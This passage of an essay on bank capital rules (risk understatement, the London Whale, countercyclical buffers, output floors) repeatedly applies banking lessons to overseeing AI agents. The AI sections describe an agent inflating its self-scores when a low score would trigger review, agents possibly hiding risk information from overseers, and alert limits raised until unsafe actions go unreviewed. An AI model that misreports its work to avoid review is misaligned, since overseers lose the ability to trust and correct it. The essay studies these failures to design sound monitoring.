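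Banks can report lower risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported trading risk varies systematically with modelling choices that the rules permit, such as the simulation method and how much past data the model uses. Banks with little equity chose the less conservative methods. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* found that banks reported lower risk weights on their loans when they faced more risk in trading, especially if they were short of capital. This link is difficult to justify on technical grounds, because taking more trading risk does not make a bank's borrowers safer.

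### The London Whale

A case at JPMorgan in 2012 shows how such a change can happen inside a bank. Its Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the positions the London Whale because they were so large. According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, the bank's own investigation traced the loss to a misguided attempt to reduce the office's RWA while keeping it profitable.

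The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that when the portfolio broke its risk limits, the breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit" (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader*, 2013). Traders, analysts and even risk staff attacked the measurements and proposed changes that would lower them. Analysts concluded that the existing value-at-risk model was too conservative, and the bank adopted another.

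The new model halved the measured risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report. By February, a separate set of risk measures had reached about 270% of its limit. Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to raise that limit and called it "old and outdated". Another model estimated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, almost exactly what the bank went on to lose, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

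*Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) reports that the spreadsheet used to calculate the value at risk also contained a formula error that lowered the result. The business publication CFO reports that an internal group had found the spreadsheet calculations "error prone", but a risk committee approved the model anyway.

So the staff wanted a lower number, and an error produced one. These explanations are compatible, because people search hard for flaws in results they dislike and more readily accept results they hoped for. If the faulty formula had doubled the measured risk, somebody in the office would probably have found the mistake within days.

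### The case for the banks

Banks' risk weights should differ because banks lend to different borrowers. The Basel Committee estimated in 2013 that about three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights between banks reflected real differences in their assets, and that the rest came from differences in banks' and supervisors' practices. Even if one bank's average risk weight is half another's, that alone does not show that anything is wrong.

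That estimate is evidence against the claim that risk weights are arbitrary, but not against the claim that they are too low. For example, three banks whose correct weights are 40, 60 and 80% might report 30, 45 and 60%. All the variation between the reported weights would reflect real differences in risk, yet each bank would hold a quarter less capital than it should.

The shortage of data is a stronger defence. A bank with 400 very safe borrowers, each with a true annual PD of 0.1%, should expect two defaults over five years. But it has about a 41% chance of seeing one or none, and its honest estimate would then be half the true figure or less. With so few defaults, careful banks will produce widely different estimates. Some will be too high, though, so scarce data cannot easily explain why German banks' estimates were too low on average.

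Competition can make the recorded PDs too low even when banks' estimates are right on average. Suppose several banks honestly assess the same firm. The most optimistic one offers the best terms and gets the business, so only its PD enters the register. Economists call this the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, and this explanation fits their finding that the gap was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. It fits the interest rates less well, because a bank that won a customer through optimism should have charged less than its rivals.

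The rules may also have made the models worse. A bank could adjust its interest rates at any time, but it had to keep using its approved model, and supervisors would question staff who overrode the model too often. If this rigidity were the cause, banks with more freedom should have done better. But the mismatch between risk weights and losses was wider under the advanced version of the rules, which gave banks more freedom.

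The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for banks, commissioned a study that found no sign of strategic adjustment. AFME's members benefit from that answer, so the study's method deserves close scrutiny, but their interest is not a reason to discard the result. Some of the academic findings are also hard to explain as simple gaming. Larger banks, which can afford the most expert help, reported higher PDs for the same firm than smaller ones did. Behn and colleagues say explicitly that they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud. Lower requirements also had benefits, which these studies do not try to weigh against the risks. German banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

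### Telling gaming from honest error

Comparing banks' risk estimates with outcomes can show that the estimates are too low, but not why. To separate gaming from error, researchers need something that changes a bank's incentive to understate risk without changing the risk itself. The rules that apply to a loan can do this, and so can the bank's shortage of capital.

| What the researcher compares | Expected from gaming | Expected from honest error | Finding |
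|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that set capital and estimates that don't, for the same firm | The first are lower | No difference | The first were 22–29% lower |
| The same bank with more and less capital | Lower estimates when capital is short | No difference | Lower estimates when capital was short |
| Reported PD and interest rate | Interest stays high when the PD is low | Interest falls with the PD | Interest was higher where the PD was lower |
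| The same bank's PD for the same firm, before and after approval | It falls | No change | No significant change |

The test in the last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it holds both the bank and the borrower constant and found no gaming. Behn and colleagues reply that a sudden drop in PDs just after approval would have alerted supervisors, so banks were more likely to be lenient with new loans. They may well be right, but their theory can then accommodate either result, so this test cannot count in its favour.

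Similarly, the shape of the risk-weight curve is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because it can justify opposite predictions. Behn and colleagues predicted the most understatement for safe borrowers, and found it. Plosser and Santos predicted the most for risky borrowers, because a bank must change their probability of default (PD) by more to reduce its capital requirement by the same amount, and they found that too. The results are compatible because one study measured proportional differences and the other measured percentage points. A 20% understatement is 0.02 percentage points on a PD of 0.1%, but 0.6 points on a PD of 3%.

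The German comparison itself also has a weakness. Supervisors used the PDs that did not set capital to decide whether to approve the model, so a bank had a reason to make those PDs look careful. Some of the gap may therefore exist because banks took more care than usual during the examination and returned to their ordinary practice afterwards.

On balance, there is strong evidence, at least for Germany, that banks reported too little risk where those reports set their capital requirements. Understated risk is linked to scarce capital in several countries, in both lending and trading, and honest error alone does not explain the link well. How much of the understatement was deliberate is unknown. None of these methods can prove that a particular bank understated its risk, because each finds a pattern only in the average of many loans or quarters.

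### Running the comparison on an AI system

The same method applies to any overseen system that reports on itself. The overseer compares what the system reports when the number counts against it with what it reports, or does, when the number does not. An AI agent's overseer can do this better than a bank supervisor can, because it can give the agent the same kind of task thousands of times under randomly chosen conditions.

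Take the agent that repairs software and scores its own work, with low scores going to an engineer. The company picks 1,000 repairs. For a random half, it tells the agent that a low score will trigger a review and may send the repair back. For the other half, it says that the score will only go into a research log. Engineers then test every repair. The results might look like this:

| | Score can trigger a review | Score only goes into a log |
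|---|---|---|
| Average score | 82% | 74% |
| Repairs that worked | 60% | 60% |
| Overestimate | 22 points | 14 points |

The agent is overconfident by 14 points when nothing depends on the score, and by another 8 when the score has consequences. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than 2.5 points between groups of this size. The company should also check that the groups' success rates match, as they do here, because an agent that expects a review might do better work.

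A result of zero would be less informative. The agent may not believe what the company tells it, or it may treat the log as another test, much as the German banks had reason to treat their unapproved models as a test. Training could also have rewarded high scores so consistently that the agent gives them whatever the stakes. Then some of the 14 points would come from the same incentive, but the experiment would not detect them.

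The overseer can then look at the agent's behaviour, which corresponds to the interest rate in the bank case. An agent might give two repairs a score of 95% but run extra tests and save a backup before only one of them. If repairs with such precautions fail more often than others with the same score, the agent's behaviour contains information about risk that its score leaves out. The agent may be hiding that information, or it may have learned when to be careful without learning to express that in a number. Either way, the overseer can use the precautions as an additional trigger for review, at least until training starts to reward the agent for avoiding reviews and the precautions disappear.

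An experiment by Barkan and colleagues includes a version of this check. When they offered models paid coding jobs, the models acted on the same inflated estimates that they reported. This suggests the models were honestly overconfident, unlike the German banks, whose prices and reported PDs moved in opposite directions.

An agent close to a limit is like a bank short of capital. Suppose a company suspends an agent after three failed repairs in a day. The company can compare the agent's scores on similar repairs when it has no failures that day with its scores when it has two. Two failures may mean that the day's work is unusually hard, in which case an honest agent's scores should fall. If they rise while the success rate does not, the limit is influencing the scores. The company could then hide the failure count from the agent, or stop using its scores when the agent is near the limit.

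## Requirements that loosen in booms and tighten in slumps

Capital requirements can fail even when every bank reports honestly. In good years few borrowers default, so honest estimates of the probability of default (PD) fall, and the requirement falls with them. Banks can then lend more, and some of the new loans go to borrowers who can repay only while the good years last. In the slump that follows, defaults rise, so the estimates and the requirement rise too. Banks cut lending when companies most need it, which deepens the slump. Economists call this pattern procyclicality.

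### How honest estimates amplify the cycle

At a PD of 1%, the €10 billion portfolio from the earlier examples needs €739 million of capital. Suppose the bank has exactly that much and cannot raise more. The amount it can lend to similar companies then depends on its estimate:

| | Estimated PD | Capital per €100 of loans | Loans that €739m supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1% | €7.39 | €10.0bn |
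| Boom | 0.5% | €5.57 | €13.3bn |
| Slump | 2% | €9.19 | €8.0bn |

If the slump follows an ordinary year, the requirement for the same loans rises by 24%, and the bank has to shrink its portfolio by about a fifth. The reduction is about 40% if the slump follows a boom in which the bank lent as much as it could.

Losses make this worse. If 2% of the borrowers in the €10 billion portfolio default and the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, it loses €90 million, twice what it expected at a PD of 1%. Interest covers the expected €45 million, and the other €45 million comes out of capital. The remaining €694 million supports only €7.6 billion of loans.

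Under a flat 8% requirement, €739 million would support €9.2 billion of loans in every row of the table. Losses would still force the bank to cut lending in the slump, so a flat requirement is procyclical too. *Basel and procyclicality* (Goodhart and Segoviano, 2004) argues that capital rules in general constrain banks in downturns but fail to restrain them in booms, and that more risk-sensitive rules can make this problem worse.

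Basel II requires banks to use a long-run average PD for each grade. This dampens the swing but doesn't remove it, because borrowers move between grades. Suppose a bank has two grades, with PDs of 0.5% and 2%. In a good year, 80% of the €10 billion is in the better grade, and the bank needs €629 million. In a bad year, only 40% is in the better grade, and the bank needs €774 million, 23% more, although neither grade's PD has changed. If the bank also doubled both PDs to match the latest defaults, it would need €966 million, 53% more than in the good year. A VoxEU column on a 2017 study by Bruno, Nocera and Resti warns against combining short-term ratings with PDs from the latest default rates, because the recession then counts twice.

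### The warning and the evidence

Three years before the Basel Committee finished the rules, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) warned that banks would hold too little capital at the top of a boom, when the danger of a crisis is greatest, and too much in the downturn.

They also objected that banks' models treat risk like the weather, as something a forecast can't change. But a bank that sells assets because its model forecasts trouble helps to push prices down. In calm times, different banks' trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models sell the same assets at the same time. Daníelsson and colleagues point to October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as traders who had all borrowed yen to buy dollar assets rushed to sell. Those traders had been copying a profitable trade, not obeying a capital rule,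 so the episode shows the danger of crowding into the same trade but not that regulation causes it. The paper's evidence on regulation comes from simulations, in which limits on value at risk made markets react more strongly to shocks and take longer to recover.

Repullo and Suarez later built a model of a banking system in which banks cannot raise new capital whenever they need it. In the model, banks hold some spare capital as a precaution, but not enough to prevent a sharp fall in lending when a recession raises the requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2013) note in *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* that, according to Repullo and Suarez, the same rules may also make banks less likely to fail in the long run.

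The published version of that paper, *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016), measures the effect in Germany after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Banks raised their PDs, and the requirement for loans under their own models rose by about half a percentage point of the loan, while the requirement for loans still under the standardised approach stayed the same. Behn and colleagues again compared loans to the same firm under the two approaches, so the firm wanting to borrow less can't explain the difference. Banks cut the loans under their own models by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the others.

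Years before the crisis, banks and supervisors had agreed on the order in which portfolios would switch to the models, so the banks could not have chosen it in response to the crisis. The 2013 draft also found that banks with below-median capital ratios cut their model-based loans by 2.9% more than better-capitalised banks did. Firms could not easily replace the missing credit. In the draft, total borrowing fell by 5 to 10% more for firms with only model-based loans than for firms with only standardised ones.

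These cuts were smaller than in the worked example, partly because the requirement rose by less. The average risk weight of 49% in the other German study implies a requirement of about 4% of each loan, so a rise of half a percentage point increases the requirement by roughly an eighth. A bank with no spare capital would have had to cut such loans by about a tenth, but most banks probably had some spare capital.

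According to the VoxEU column, risk-weighted assets (RWA) fell as a share of total assets at the 50 largest EU banking groups between 2008 and 2014, although credit risk rose in most countries. This doesn't necessarily contradict the loop, because banks were switching to their own models during those years, and the switch itself tends to lower RWA. The average requirement can therefore fall in a slump while the requirement for loans already under a model rises. Bruno and colleagues still found that banks that relied more on internal models cut corporate lending more, or increased it less. They compared different banks, so their study isolates the effect of the models less cleanly than the German one.

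### Estimates that cover a whole cycle

One remedy is to rate borrowers by how they would fare over a whole business cycle. A hotel company would then keep the same grade through tourism booms and slumps. The bank would react more slowly to a lasting decline, though, because it would first have to decide whether the company's trouble will pass.

An average default rate also has to include a slump. If 0.5% of borrowers default in good years and 2% in bad ones, the average over a decade with two bad years is 0.8%. A five-year average taken late in a boom covers only good years, so it is still 0.5%. An alarm limit that follows an AI agent's recent record has a similar problem, because it treats the agent's recent behaviour as normal.

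In *Procyclicality and the new Basel Accord*, Tsomocos, Catarineu-Rabell and Jackson (2003) modelled how banks choose their ratings and concluded that banks would not choose stable ones on their own, so regulators would have to give them a reason to.

### A buffer for credit booms

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee left the PDs free to move and added a second requirement meant to move in the opposite direction. Under its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), authorities can raise this buffer to 2.5% of RWA when credit grows dangerously fast and cut it to zero in times of stress. A bank that uses the buffer can keep lending but has to limit payouts such as dividends.

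Authorities start from a guide that compares private borrowing with the size of the economy:

- gap = (private credit ÷ GDP × 100) − its long-term trend
- buffer = 0 if the gap is below 2 points, and 2.5% if it is above 10
- in between, buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If private credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide gives a buffer of 1.25%.

When the estimated PD on the €10 billion portfolio falls from 1% to 0.5% in a boom, the capital requirement falls by €182 million, and a full buffer adds back nearly all of that, €174 million. But the buffer is a percentage of RWA, so the lower PD estimate also shrinks the buffer, from €231 million to €174 million.

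A single bank can't move the guide much by changing its model, because the guide counts all private credit, including loans from nonbank lenders. The banking system as a whole can move it, though. The trend gives more weight to recent years, so a long boom gradually raises the amount of credit that counts as normal.

A recession can also push the guide in the wrong direction. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 146%, which gives a buffer of about 0.6%. If GDP then falls by 4% while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 156% and the guide gives the full 2.5%. *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (Repullo and Saurina, 2011) argues that authorities who applied the guide mechanically would tend to lower requirements when growth is high and raise them when it is low. It proposes smoothing the minimum requirement by a fixed rule instead. The Committee acknowledges the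 problem in its guidance and tells authorities to use judgement.

### What authorities did with the buffer

Authorities that can use judgement to ignore a bad signal can also use it to do nothing. According to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), only eight of its 27 member jurisdictions had set or announced a buffer before the Covid-19 pandemic. Seven of the eight cut theirs in early 2020. None of the releases up to 2022 followed a credit boom, so the buffer had not yet been tested in the kind of crisis it was designed for.

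The evidence on whether the buffer works is mixed. One study the Committee cites found that Swiss banks constrained by the buffer slowed their mortgage lending, as intended. During the pandemic, cuts in capital requirements generally helped banks to keep lending, but the evidence is weaker for cuts to this buffer than for other cuts. Few countries had a buffer to release, and governments were supporting borrowers at the same time. Banks also seemed reluctant to let their capital fall below a regulatory line even when allowed to, which would limit how much releasing the buffer helps lending.

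Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities do not follow the credit guide when they set the buffer. They calculate that if authorities had followed the guide before the 2008 crisis, banks would have had enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising them. The Bank of England, however, estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5% in 2007, rather than 2.5%, to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The two results may be compatible, because avoiding a rescue takes less capital than getting through a crisis without cutting lending sharply.

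Following the guide might also lead authorities to release the buffer too late, since credit can keep growing after trouble has started. In 2020, authorities released buffers without waiting for the guide, so their failure to build buffers is better documented than any failure to release them. In their 2013 draft, Behn and colleagues doubted that a countercyclical buffer would have helped against a shock as sudden as Lehman's collapse.

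Many authorities have since stopped trying to time the cycle so precisely. They keep the buffer above zero in ordinary years so that they can release it when a shock arrives without a credit boom before it. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this approach or were adopting it, with rates from 0.5 to 2%.

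Some of them set the rate with stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would lose in an imagined recession. If a test shows a bank's capital ratio falling by three percentage points, the bank needs to start at least that far above its minimum. A run of good years lowers estimated PDs, but it doesn't necessarily make the imagined recession milder. The Bank of England ties the severity of its scenarios to the weaknesses it sees in the financial system, so a boom that builds up debt should lead to a harsher test. It treats the results as one piece of evidence rather than a formula, so the authorities are still responsible for imagining a bad enough recession while times are good.

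### When reviewers run out of time

For a company that monitors an AI agent, the scarce resource is reviewers' time. Suppose a team can review 200 alerts a day, and the company wants a person to look at every alert. The amount of work it can give the agent then depends on how often the agent's actions set off an alert:

| | Alerts per 100 actions | Actions a day that the team can cover |
|---|---|---|
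| Ordinary month | 2 | 10,000 |
| Quiet month | 1 | 20,000 |
| Bad month | 4 | 5,000 |

In quiet months the company gives the agent more work, just as a bank lends more in a boom. In a bad month, the agent's 20,000 actions a day produce 800 alerts. A bank in this position has to cut its lending because it cannot change the requirement. The company can instead raise the alert limit until only 200 actions a day exceed it. The agent then keeps working at the same rate, and the other 600 actions that would have triggered alerts go unreviewed.

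It is an inference that companies will raise limits their AI agents keep breaking, but banking has a documented parallel. JPMorgan raised the risk limits on the London Whale's portfolio when it kept breaking them. Anyone who has to deal with the alerts and can also change the limit faces the same temptation.

An alert limit that follows the workload is in one respect more dangerous than a bank's capital requirement, because it loosens when the AI agent is behaving worst. The bank's requirement tightens in a slump, which hurts borrowers but protects the bank's lenders.

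Raising the limit can still be right, for instance if a software update has made the monitor flag harmless actions. The company can check by reviewing a random 50 of the 600 extra alerts. Even if all 50 are harmless, up to 6% of the other 550 could plausibly be bad, or about 33 bad actions a day.

Otherwise the safer response is to slow the agent down, and spare review capacity makes the necessary cut smaller. If the company had kept the agent at 10,000 actions a day through the quiet months, it would have to halve the agent's work in the bad month instead of cutting it by three quarters. Reviewers with free time look like waste in a quiet month, as a capital buffer does in a boom, so somebody has to defend the spending before the need for it is obvious.

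The Basel Committee recommends that authorities say how long they expect a buffer release to last. A raised alert limit could likewise expire after a week unless somebody renews it. Banks get up to 12 months' warning before a buffer rises, while a cut takes effect at once so that banks can keep lending. These notice rules should probably be reversed for AI agents, because for most of them a sudden loosening of the limit is more dangerous than a sudden slowdown. The overseer should be able to tighten a limit immediately but have to wait before loosening it.

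### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Competition can loosen a developer's safeguards even if its own systems have not changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

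- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. Legal duties apply however careless a rival is, so a clause like this matters most for those voluntary practices.

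The third condition contains the main argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm and may send customers to the less careful company. The public acknowledgement is also a protection, because outsiders can object to a change they know about.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI announced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Under the clause, OpenAI itself judges whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards, and a company under that kind of competitive pressure is poorly placed to make that judgement.

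Careful judgements can together add a lot of risk. Suppose a reckless release raises the yearly chance of a severe incident to 1%, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.1 percentage points. Each of the four can reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the risk by 40%, to 1.4%. Daníelsson and colleagues described the same problem among banks, where each sale makes sense for the seller but the sales together deepen the crisis.

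The fourth condition prevents the worst version of this race, because two developers that each promise to stay more protective than the other cannot keep undercutting each other. But both can still lower their safeguards towards those of a third developer that has made no such promise, and they can do so again whenever a less careful one appears. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

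*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, objects that the same update also stopped treating unknown risks as a category to prepare for, and instead relies on revising the framework once such risks become known. By contrast, some bank authorities now prepare for unknown risks by keeping a buffer in ordinary years, after finding that their indicators often failed to predict the shocks that mattered.

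Bank regulators also faced the problem of less careful competitors, and they dealt with it by extending the stricter rule to foreign banks. When a country raises its countercyclical buffer, other Basel members apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans in that country. Their supervisors may set a higher rate but not a lower one. Foreign banks therefore cannot take over the lending that local banks give up, and the country has less reason to fear acting first. An AI developer cannot impose its safeguards on a rival, so a similar arrangement for AI would need governments to agree.

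## Output floors, a minimum that internal models cannot lower

Applying a strict capital rule to foreign banks too keeps competition from weakening it, but a bank can still use its own models to lower its requirement. In 2017 the Basel Committee added an output floor, which limits how far those models can reduce a bank's total requirement.

### How the floor works

Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank with approved models calculates its risk-weighted assets (RWA) twice, once with its models and once with only the standardised approaches, in which regulators set the risk weights. Then:

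- RWA that count = the larger of modelled RWA and 72.5% of standardised RWA

Suppose a bank's only asset is the €10 billion portfolio of company loans from the earlier examples, which has a standardised risk weight of 100%. The floor is then €7.25 billion of RWA, or €580 million of capital.

| Reported PD | Modelled risk weight | Risk weight that counts | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
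|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 92.3% | €739m | €739m |
| 0.55% | 72.6% | 72.6% | €581m | €581m |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | 72.5% | €557m | €580m |
| 0.25% | 49.5% | 72.5% | €396m | €580m |

If the true PD is 1%, the bank can still save €159 million of capital by reporting about 0.55%. Reporting 0.25% would save another €184 million without the floor, but saves nothing more with it. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, the floor cuts the most the bank can gain by reporting 0.25% from about €17 million a year to €8 million, so a penalty half the size is enough to deter it.

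A bank whose modelled RWA is well below the floor can correct a doubtful estimate without needing more capital. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank has modelled RWA of 76 and standardised RWA of 140, so the floor is 101.5. One of its loan portfolios counts for 5 under the bank's model and 32 under the standardised approach. The bank could raise the 5 to 30, and its modelled total would be 101, still below the floor.

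The floor also steadies the requirement over the business cycle, which OSFI's *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* lists as one of the reasons for having it. If the estimated PD moves between 0.25% in good years and 1% in bad ones, a slump raises the requirement for the €10 billion portfolio by €343 million without the floor and by €159 million with it. OSFI adds that government support during the Covid-19 pandemic kept many borrowers from defaulting. Models fitted to data from those years will predict fewer defaults than a recession without such support would cause, even if nobody at the bank is gaming them.

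### One floor for the whole bank

The floor applies to the bank's total RWA, so a bank can still profit from understating the risk of one portfolio if its other portfolios keep the total above the floor. Suppose the bank has a second €10 billion portfolio, of riskier companies, with a modelled weight of 115% and a standardised weight of 100%. The floor for the two portfolios together is €14.5 billion of RWA. If the bank cuts the modelled weight of the safer portfolio from 92% to 49%, its modelled total falls from €20.7 billion to €16.4 billion. That is still above the floor, so the bank keeps the whole saving of €343 million.

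Using bank accounts for early 2024, OSFI estimated that a 72.5% floor would raise the RWA of five of Canada's six largest banks by a total of C$85 billion. It would not raise the RWA of the sixth, Toronto-Dominion. By the formula in the note, that bank could lower its modelled RWA by roughly another C$18 billion before reaching the floor. The floor would therefore not stop Toronto-Dominion from making its models a little more lenient, though this doesn't suggest that the models are wrong.

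The German loans that Behn and colleagues studied give an idea of how much this matters. The table shows what separate floors for each group of borrowers would have required, assuming a standardised weight of 100% for every loan.

| Reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | With a separate floor | From actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | €1.9 | €5.8 | €6.1 |
| 0.12–0.39% | €3.9 | €5.8 | €7.8 |
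| 0.39–1.14% | €6.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | €13.5 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By a rough calculation from these figures, separate floors would have restored nearly three quarters of the missing capital. A single floor under the total, treating the 45 banks as one, would have restored only a little over a third, because the large requirement for the riskiest loans counts towards the total. Either way, the floor helps most where the banks' estimates were worst, among the borrowers that looked safest. It does not correct moderate understatement of ordinary risks, as in the third row.

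### Input floors and the leverage ratio

Regulators also set input floors, which are minimum values for individual estimates. Basel II set a minimum PD of 0.03%. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed raising it to 0.05% for loans to companies and adding a minimum loss given default (LGD) of 25% for unsecured loans to companies. The final 2017 rules kept both figures.

An input floor applies to every loan, so a bank can't offset it in one portfolio with room in another. But it affects only extreme values. If a bank reports a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%, the reported value is still well above the input floor, so the floor has no effect. With a PD of 0.05% and an LGD of 45%, the €10 billion portfolio needs €157 million of capital, and lowering the LGD to 25% reduces that to €87 million. Both amounts are far below the output floor of €580 million.

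The leverage ratio ignores risk, like the limit Blum analysed. Basel III requires a bank to hold Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best, equal to at least 3% of its total exposures. For the €10 billion portfolio, that is €300 million, regardless of the bank's models or the regulators' risk weights. The output floor requires €435 million of Tier 1 capital, because Tier 1 capital must be at least 6% of RWA.

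GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, an opinion piece on the 2016 proposals, describes the leverage ratio as a back-up and a sense check. If too many assets end up with low risk weights, the leverage ratio becomes the binding limit. The article argues that regulators with this back-up don't need an output floor as well. However, a leverage ratio strict enough to replace the output floor would require a lot of capital from banks with safe assets, because it treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike. The output floor keeps the regulators' distinctions between kinds of asset and limits only the distinctions made by the bank's own models.

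### The case against the floor

In *Bank internal ratings*, Resti (2016) accepts that banks may have used their models to save capital, but argues that floors are the wrong remedy because they constrain good and bad models alike. If two banks each report a PD of 0.25% for a €10 billion portfolio, but the true PD is 0.25% at one and 1% at the other, the floor requires €580 million from each. The accurate bank then holds €184 million more than the formula requires, while the other still holds €159 million too little.

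The reply is that a supervisor often can't tell the two banks apart, and without a floor the second would be short by €343 million. Resti would use floors more selectively, for example on models that use poor data or have predicted badly, and tighten them until the bank fixes the model. This would spare the honest bank, but the supervisor would first have to find the bad models, and safe borrowers default so rarely that finding them can take years. Resti concedes that closer supervision would strain supervisors' staff and skills.

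Penalising safe lending may also push banks towards riskier loans. Once the floor applies, the honest bank's shareholders earn less on each euro of capital, so its managers look for ways to raise profits. They can replace loans that have a PD of 0.25% with loans that have a PD of 0.55% and pay more interest, without needing more capital. Resti calls this room for extra risk an additional "risk budget". Expected defaults more than double, while the supervisor sees only that the bank holds more capital than it did before the floor. A flat 100% risk weight under the first Basel accord had the same weakness.

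The incentive behind this objection is real, but Resti illustrates it with a stylised diagram rather than data, so its size is unknown. The bank in his example would still hold the full amount that the formula requires for its new, riskier loans. The incentive also disappears if the bank's total is above the floor, because a riskier loan then raises the requirement. When Resti wrote, the Committee had not said whether the floor would apply to each portfolio or to the total, and he expected the shift towards risk to be stronger if each loan or portfolio had its own minimum. Compared with separate floors, a single floor on the total therefore gives banks less reason to abandon their safest lending but more room to understate the risk of one portfolio.

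The floor also depends on the accuracy of the standardised weights used to calculate it. If a group of loans deserves a weight of 150% but the regulators' table gives 100%, a bank can go down to 72.5%, less than half the weight it should use. Resti complained that the Committee wanted to discipline models, some of which had been in use for years, with a new standardised approach that nobody had tested. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that Canadian banks have used the new approach since 2023, though not yet through a deep recession. A standardised weight is still useful if it is roughly right and the bank can't change it, because a bank that wants a lower one must persuade its regulators instead of its own analysts.

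Resti and GlobalCapital both worry about how the floor will affect internal models. Resti points out that banks have spent heavily on data, specialists and validation, and GlobalCapital asks why they would bother if the capital savings become negligible. With a floor at 72.5%, a bank can still reduce its requirement by up to 27.5% compared with the standardised approach. If a bank stops maintaining its model once the capital savings end, it was probably not using the model much to choose or price loans, which supervisors have reason to want to know.

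### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Basel Committee planned for countries to start the floor at 50% in 2023 and reach 72.5% in 2028. Most large jurisdictions are behind this schedule, and some are reconsidering the floor itself. OSFI started Canada's floor at 65% in 2023. It then delayed the last increases to see when other countries would act, and put them on hold in February 2025.

**United States.** The largest American banks currently calculate their capital ratios both with and without models, and the lower ratio counts. As Resti noted, this amounts to a floor of 100%. On 19 March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed to replace both calculations with a single one. The proposal treats loans and trading very differently, although news coverage described it as a rejection of the output floor.

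The agencies would stop using internal models to set capital requirements for loans. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calls this the proposal's most significant departure from the international standard and says it means higher capital charges for American banks than for their foreign peers. A floor would then have no modelled loan requirements to limit. The Basel rules explicitly allow a country to use only standardised approaches.

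For trading, banks would keep their models and there would be no floor. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, objected that the agencies would instead use the standardised figure as a cap. The difference is easiest to see for a bank with only trading risk and a standardised figure of 100:

| Modelled RWA | RWA that count with a 72.5% floor | RWA that count with a cap |
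|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

With a cap, a bank's model can lower its requirement but can never raise it above the regulators' figure. This reverses the Basel arrangement. Barr, the only governor to vote against the package, warned that it could set off a "race to the bottom" among countries. According to staff answers in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), the proposal alone would raise risk-weighted assets (RWA) for trading, but together with planned changes to the stress tests, it would cut the capital that large banks need for market risk by about 6%. If trading is defined more broadly to include derivatives, the requirement would rise moderately.

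Banks' own judgements would also still affect the requirement for loans. According to *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, a loan to a company would get a weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system classed the company as investment grade, meaning fairly safe. On a €10 billion portfolio, this would lower the requirement by €280 million compared with a weight of 100%. The bank would have to use the ratings in its business decisions and have the system independently validated every year. It would make a yes-or-no decision about each borrower instead of reporting a PD that feeds into a formula, but a "yes" would greatly reduce the requirement. The evidence that banks understated their PDs is a reason to watch the borrowers rated just above the investment-grade line.

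The agencies took comments until 18 June and proposed no start date. In July, R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) forecast a final rule no earlier than late 2026, with a phase-in probably starting in 2027.

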